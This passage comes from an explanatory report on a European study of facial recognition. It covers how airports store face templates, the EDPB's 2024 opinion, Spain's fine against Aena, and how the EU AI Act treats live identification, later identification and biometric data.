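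Star Alliance, an airline group, came closest to enrolling passengers permanently. Frequent flyers take a selfie and scan an identity document with their phones, and the system stores an encrypted face template in a cloud database. On the day of a flight, it sends the template to the airport, where cameras compare passengers' faces with the templates for that day. By 2022 the service covered Lufthansa, Swiss and Austrian Airlines at Frankfurt, Munich, Hamburg and Vienna. Star Alliance also planned to extend it to lounges, a use the CNIL had refused in Lyon. A Star Alliance executive said the group had consulted Germany's federal authorities, but Christakis and colleagues found no published position from them.

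Christakis and colleagues warned that French airports might be forbidden to do what Frankfurt and Munich airports did under the same regulation. The warning was reasonable, but it was not yet evidence of a conflict between regulators, because the CNIL had stated a position on permanent storage and regulators in Spain and Germany had not.

### The European opinion and the Spanish fine

Christakis and colleagues recommended that the EDPB issue guidance, as the CNIL had suggested in 2020. The EDPB did so in May 2024, at the CNIL's request, in *Opinion 11/2024* (2024). It considered the use of facial recognition to speed up passenger flow at security, bag drop, boarding and lounges. According to Riehle's *EDPB Opinion on Facial Recognition Technology at Airports*, the EDPB tested four ways of storing templates against the GDPR's rules on storage limits, security and data protection by design;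 she does not list consent among the provisions.

The EDPB found that storing the template only on the passenger's device could be acceptable if the operator shows that no less intrusive solution would work as well. It also accepted a central database in which each template is encrypted with a key that only the passenger holds. Balajawahar (2024) explains that the passenger's app displays a QR code containing the key, and the checkpoint fetches the encrypted template and compares it with the passenger's face locally. The operator learns only whether they match. Both designs need further safeguards.

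The other two designs keep templates centrally, at the airport or in an airline's cloud, without giving passengers the keys. According to Passenger Terminal Today, a trade publication, the EDPB held that these designs cannot be compatible with data protection by design and by default. The headline of Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Board rules that use of facial recognition in airports* (2024) overstates the result by calling facial recognition at airports "incompatible" with the GDPR.

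The EDPB's opinion largely adopts the CNIL's 2020 position. MONA's trial database resembles the rejected airport design, and Star Alliance's system, as the company described it in 2022, resembles the rejected cloud design. The EDPB did not rule on either company, and both may have changed their systems since.

In Spain, the AEPD fined Aena €10,043,002 for infringing Article 35 of the GDPR, which requires impact assessments, according to the AEPD's notice in the official gazette, *Resolución de 4 de marzo de 2026* (2026). Enforcement Tracker's *Aena, S.M.E., S.A* dates the decision to 6 November 2025. The fine concerns facial recognition trials at several airports, including Barcelona, according to Ara's *Record fine levied against Aena for facial recognition at El Prat airport*.

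According to Enforcement Tracker's summary, Aena failed to carry out an assessment beforehand. Aena (2025) says that it prepared assessments before the programmes began, but that the AEPD found them inadequate. The law firm CMS supports this account, reporting that the assessment did not show that the processing was necessary and proportionate. The AEPD also temporarily suspended the processing of biometric data. Aena calls the infringement formal and stresses that passengers consented and no data leaked. It announced that it would go to court and restart the programme as soon as possible.

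Aena's description understates the failure. An operator must explain in the impact assessment why it needs a face check when passengers already have boarding passes, and their consent does not show that the check is necessary. But the published infringement is about the assessment, so the fine does not prove that the AEPD would reject every central database.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a change to the GDPR that makes a similar distinction about storage. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, included an exception for biometric data needed to verify a person's identity, if that person has sole control of the data or the means of verification. A template on a passenger's phone could qualify, but not one that an airline can unlock by itself. Operators would still have to show that the check was necessary, but they would not need explicit consent,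 so the proposal could matter most where consent is doubtful, as in schools and workplaces.

### Assessments that nobody published

Christakis and colleagues could confirm that operators had carried out impact assessments in only three of the seven cases (PARAFE, the French high schools and MONA), and none of these assessments was public. Their recommendations say that operators already seem to assess such systems in every case, which their own count does not support. They could not find out whether the operators in the other four cases, including Aena, had done an assessment. In June 2022, the month after Part 3 appeared, the foundation Éticas Data Society asked Aena for its assessment and later complained to Spain's transparency council, according to the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno's *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2023).

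Christakis and colleagues found no published evaluation of how well any of the seven systems worked. For PARAFE, they had only press reports of faults, such as a gate scanning a face printed on a T-shirt, and a claim by the supplier, Thales, that a face check takes 10 to 15 seconds, compared with 30 to 45 for fingerprints. They found no complaints of bias in these systems, but without independent tests, that is only weak evidence that the systems were unbiased.

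The best general figures came from the US standards institute NIST, which found in 2021 that several algorithms could confirm airline passengers' identities with at least 99.5 per cent accuracy. At 99.5 per cent, one passenger in 200 would still need a manual check. But NIST used simulated conditions, and lighting, camera positions and staff affect the results at a real gate.

Christakis and colleagues therefore recommend that operators publish their impact assessments, or at least an outline where trade secrets are involved. Operators should also evaluate each system on site and compare it with a check that does not use faces. They must be able to prove that they comply with the GDPR, and should prefer verification to identification where possible. People who decline the face check must have an equally available and effective alternative. An airport that closes its staffed desks to save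 money would undermine the consent its gates depend on.

The MAPFRE report recommended that the EDPB settle how the rules on central databases and storage apply, and explain what a good impact assessment and a good evaluation should contain. The EDPB's 2024 opinion deals with storage at airports. It does not cover face payments in shops and canteens, although the report had named "pay by face" as another area where national regulators might disagree.

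## The report's arguments and the EU AI Act

In their last recommendation in Part 3, addressed to lawmakers, Christakis and colleagues wrote that anyone who wants to ban facial recognition should first decide whether the ban is meant to cover passport gates and canteen tills, and word it accordingly. The EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act at the time, and some of the calls for a ban were very broad.

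### The positions in 2021 and 2022

The Commission's draft of April 2021 proposed a fairly narrow prohibition. It would have barred the police from using "real-time remote biometric identification" in publicly accessible places, with exceptions. "Remote" meant matching people at a distance against a database, without knowing in advance whether they would be present. The prohibition did not cover shops, airports and stadiums acting for their own purposes.

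Christakis and colleagues describe in Part 1 how politicians from France's governing party wanted to allow more trials of facial recognition. In May 2021 the MP Didier Baichère introduced a bill to allow experiments with four kinds of use: access and payment, security, marketing, and health or social services. That September another MP, Jean-Michel Mis, recommended trials of live facial recognition under existing law, and possibly a temporary law limited to counter-terrorism. In May 2022 the Sénat unanimously backed a three-year experimental law. None of these proposals had become law when Part 1 appeared, probably because the subject was too controversial before the 2022 elections.

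Some NGOs suspected that such trials were meant more to win over the public than to test anything. The CNIL had warned in 2019 that experiments must not accustom people to intrusive surveillance. Its refusals angered politicians. After it stopped facial recognition at the two school gates in the south of France, the region's president, Renaud Muselier, accused it of a "dusty ideology". Estrosi, the mayor of Nice, asked the prime minister to review the CNIL's powers.

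Reclaim Your Face, a campaign by dozens of NGOs, wanted a ban on "biometric mass surveillance", which it defined as processing people's biometric data in an "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted manner". Its official EU petition had 70,668 of the million signatures it needed when Part 1 went to press. In October 2021 the European Parliament also called for a ban on facial recognition in public spaces, in a resolution on AI in policing. Liberals, Social Democrats, Greens and the left supported it, while the Christian Democrats voted almost unanimously against the ban, according to Eurasia Review's *Facial Recognition Technologies Already Used In 11 EU Countries And Counting*. A month later Germany's new coalition pledged that European law should exclude "biometric recognition in public spaces".

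In June 2021 Europe's data protection regulators, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, had used even stronger words, calling for "a general ban" on using AI to recognise faces, gait, voices and other human features in publicly accessible spaces, "in any context". Taken literally, this would cover facial recognition at passport gates. But the preceding paragraph of their opinion deals only with live identification by the police, and Christakis and colleagues could not tell whether the regulators meant to ban all these uses or only that one.

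Parliament's lead negotiators disagreed about banning remote identification. Brando Benifei, a Social Democrat, said he personally supported a ban, while Dragoș Tudorache, a Liberal, said he did not believe in an outright one. Their joint draft report of April 2022 covered only the points on which they could easily agree, so it left out remote identification. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green, proposed prohibiting remote identification in public places for everyone and deleting the exceptions for the police. The governments of France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark had claimed that public security might justify its use under strict conditions.

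### Would a ban close the passport gates?

A gate that compares a traveller's face with a passport performs biometric recognition in a public space. Christakis and colleagues therefore warned that a ban worded like the German pledge would probably outlaw every system they had examined in Part 3. They thought the Commission's draft would not outlaw them, because it covered only remote identification. They wrote that even Lagodinsky's amendment should not affect access systems, but that it would be better to say so in the text.

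Christakis and colleagues were less sure about systems such as the one tested at Lyon airport, which identify people by searching a database for their faces before admitting them. In a footnote, they asked whether lawmakers would have to invent a category of "non-remote biometric identification" for such systems.

Campaigners could reply that nobody had asked for passport gates to be closed. A voluntary gate is neither indiscriminate nor arbitrarily targeted, so it falls outside Reclaim Your Face's definition. This is a fair reply for the campaign's central demand, but not for everything its supporters wrote. EDRi, one of its founders, also asked in August 2021 for a general ban on the automated recognition of human features in public places. *Facial recognition in European cities*, an overview by the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, includes deployments in schools in its account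 of biometric mass surveillance in Nice. The report's warning was justified for a few broadly worded statements, but applied less to the amendments that Parliament was considering.

The final Act is clearer than the draft. It defines a remote system as one that identifies people "without their active involvement, typically at a distance". The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025 and not binding, apply this definition to specific cases. An airport e-gate is outside the prohibition because it performs verification. A camera at the entrance to a power station is also outside it, even if it compares each face with a database of authorised people, which largely answers the question in the footnote. In a metro station, passengers who walk up to a biometric ticket barrier are actively involved, but those who pass under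 a ceiling camera are not, even if a sign tells them about it. Passport gates would be outside the prohibition anyway, because the Act does not count border-control areas as publicly accessible.

Under Recital 15 of the Act, as reproduced by DATUREX (2024), a German data protection firm, a system can count as biometric identification "irrespective of whether the individual has given its consent or not". The recital excludes systems whose "sole purpose" is to confirm an identity for access to a service, a device or premises. The word "sole" could matter for plans like the one for the two French schools, which included tracking people's movements on the site. That part would not have qualified for the exclusion. Excluded systems are still subject to the GDPR.

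### Live and later identification

The Act distinguishes between live and later identification by the police, as the Commission's draft did. Christakis and colleagues thought scale was often more significant than timing, but they gave the point only a few sentences in Part 2 and left the rest to Parts 4 and 5, which are missing, so the fuller arguments have to come from other writers.

The report cites the legal scholar Nóra Ni Loideain, who complained in 2021 that the draft AI Act did not explain the "significant delay" that separates later identification from live identification. She also asked why the delay between taking someone's picture and processing it should determine how intrusive the processing is.

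Campaigners concluded that the law should ban both real-time and later identification. Greens/EFA argue that later identification amounts to mass surveillance even when the police are looking for a specific person. Their main example is Hungary, where the authorities can search footage from 35,000 cameras through one central system. The system had produced 6,000 matches and led to 250 stop-and-searches and four arrests. In Hamburg, the police used facial recognition on protesters after the G20 summit and then spent three years in a legal dispute with the city's data protection authority.

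Catherine Jasserand, a researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, argued at a 2023 workshop that identifying people later requires constant recording, because the police cannot know which footage they will need, Biometric Update reported. Someone deciding whether to join a demonstration may also care little whether the police identify participants within seconds or the following week.

A rule based on scale would restrict any system that makes templates of a whole crowd, whether immediately or a day later. It could still allow a detective to search a police file with one suspect's photograph, which the campaigners' double ban might prevent by prohibiting all later identification.

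The lawmakers treated live use more severely because, according to the Act's recitals, it can make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from assembling. It also has immediate effects and leaves little opportunity to check or correct a result. This last reason seems sound to the extent that an officer with a live alert must decide within moments whether to stop somebody, while a detective with a list of candidates can look for other evidence first. It supports stricter rules for live use but does not show that later use is harmless.

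Under Article 5 of the Act, the police may identify people live in public places only where this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
- to find suspects in listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

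A national law must also permit the use. In June 2023, Parliament voted for a complete ban on live identification, a position closer to Benifei's view than to Tudorache's. But it accepted these exceptions in the final negotiations that December.

The Act permits later identification but classes it as "high-risk", which brings additional duties. Article 26(10) requires the police to obtain authorisation from a court or a similar authority, at the latest within 48 hours, except for the initial identification of a potential suspect. It also forbids untargeted use without any link to an offence, a threat or a missing person. This excludes some of what worried the critics, but the restriction depends on the purpose of the search, regardless of how many faces the police process.

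The European Commission's examples show that classifying searches by timing can give very different results from classifying them by scale. Identifying all visitors as they enter a concert is live identification, but filming them all and running the software on the recording after an incident is later identification, even though the software may process exactly the same faces. An officer who secretly photographs one person and immediately searches a database may violate the prohibition, depending on the circumstances. Judged by scale, the two concert searches would be in the same category, and the photograph would be the less serious case.

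The Commission also suggests that a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place. This makes the rule easier to apply but does not answer Ni Loideain's question about intrusiveness.

Scale is a factor elsewhere in the Act. Its recitals justify excluding access systems partly by contrasting them with remote systems, which may process the data of many people without their active involvement.

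### Two definitions of biometric data

The GDPR counts data as biometric only if they "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person. The Commission's draft copied this definition and used it to define emotion recognition and the sorting of people into categories such as age or ethnic origin. As a result, if a camera system could classify a passer-by as angry but could not identify the person, its data would not be biometric. The system would then not legally count as emotion recognition, so the rules for emotion recognition systems would not apply.

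Two solutions appeared in April 2022. France, which then chaired the Council of ministers, proposed deleting the words about unique identification. Benifei and Tudorache, following an earlier proposal by Lagodinsky, kept the definition and added a new category, "biometrics-based data". It would cover data from the technical processing of signals such as facial expressions, pulse or gait, whether or not the data could identify anyone. A 2021 study for Parliament had illustrated the idea with a video of somebody smiling. The video itself would not count as biometrics-based data, but data produced by software that distinguishes a smiling person from one in a different mood would.

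Christakis and colleagues objected to both. They found it "difficult to imagine" how the AI Act could define biometric data differently from the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive. They thought the new category was so similar to the old one that it might add to the confusion. Kindt had already counted four legal categories of data about bodily characteristics, and this would be a fifth. They also expected NGOs to demand GDPR-style protection for the new category, which might eventually replace the narrower definition in the GDPR itself. These concerns were reasonable, but Part 1 proposed no other wording to close the gap.

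The Act adopted the French solution. Article 3(34) repeats the GDPR definition of biometric data almost word for word, including the confusing example of "facial images", but omits the clause on unique identification. The Act's definition of emotion recognition refers to "biometric data", so it did not need Parliament's extra category. EU law now has two definitions of the same term, which Christakis and colleagues had found hard to imagine.

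The Commission's guidelines address the difference mainly in a footnote. The Commission reads the Act's definition of biometric data broadly, as covering data used for emotion recognition, categorisation or other purposes, and adds that the GDPR definition still applies under data protection rules. Under Recital 14, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 14* (2024), the Act's term should be interpreted "in light of" the GDPR's. Under the draft, the two were to be interpreted consistently, which would be difficult now that the wording differs.

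The two definitions can coexist in practice if people remember which law they are applying. If a shop's cameras infer that customers are angry but cannot identify them, the shop is processing biometric data under the AI Act, but only ordinary, non-biometric personal data under the GDPR.

The Act also separates some uses of face analysis that the MAPFRE table groups in one row. The Commission excludes clothes and accessories from biometric categorisation, so software that only counts face masks, such as Datakalab's, would probably fall outside those rules. A lie detector like the one in the iBorderCtrl border project would probably count as emotion recognition, because the definition includes a person's intentions. Concluding that someone is happy also counts, but noting that they are smiling does not. The Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except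 for medical or safety reasons, and treats it as high-risk elsewhere.

### What applies in December 2026

The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The rules for high-risk biometric systems were due to follow on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. According to the regulation's recitals, technical standards and national supervisory structures were late.

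| Use | Rule in the Act | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police in public places | Prohibited, with three exceptions | February 2025 |
| Emotion recognition at work or in education | Prohibited, except for medical or safety reasons | February 2025 |
| Inferring race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data | Prohibited, with an exception for labelling lawful datasets | February 2025 |
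| Later identification by police | High-risk, with authorisation | December 2027 |
| Remote identification by shops or stadiums for their own purposes | High-risk | December 2027 |
| Face checks solely for access | Outside the rules on remote identification | n/a |

The postponement temporarily widens the gap between live and later identification. Until December 2027, the Act does not require police who search old recordings to obtain the authorisation described in Article 26(10), so the limits on these searches come mainly from the Law Enforcement Directive and national law. National police forces that use one of the exceptions for live identification must already meet the conditions in Article 5, but the additional high-risk duties come later. A supermarket that scans its customers on its own behalf also has no high-risk duties under the Act yet, but the GDPR already applies to it, as Mercadona's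 fine showed.

### Press, scholarly and official reception

The trade publication Biometric Update quickly reported the study's findings but did not test them. In May 2022, its article *Facial recognition in Europe* covered Part 1 together with the EDPB's draft guidelines on police use, and called the two somewhat complementary. It reported that both pointed to contradictions in how EU law defines biometric data. In July, Biometric Update summarised Part 3 and quoted its warning about broad bans at length.

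In June 2023, the week Parliament was due to vote on its position on the AI Act, Christakis spoke about the stances of European regulators at a workshop of the European Association for Biometrics. Biometric Update's report of the talk did not mention MAPFRE. The workshop was about Jasserand's three-year project, and her conclusions were less favourable to the technology. She found that the impact assessments for the Act had not shown that facial recognition in public was necessary or effective, or that there were no alternatives.

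At least one official close to the legislation, Irina Orssich of the European Commission, reviewed the study before it was published. Its arguments therefore reached the Commission, but her review does not show that they changed anything.

Agreement with the study is even weaker evidence of influence. In 2022, a group of ethicists also argued against a general ban and for weighing the risks of each use separately, but they had submitted their article to a journal in March, before any part of MAPFRE appeared. The CNIL had recommended the same approach in 2019.

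The Act also gives little reason to think that the study influenced it. The Commission's draft already left most access systems alone in April 2021, two months before the project began. Lawmakers kept the distinction between live and later identification, which Christakis and colleagues considered less important than scale, and adopted the French definition that the researchers had objected to.
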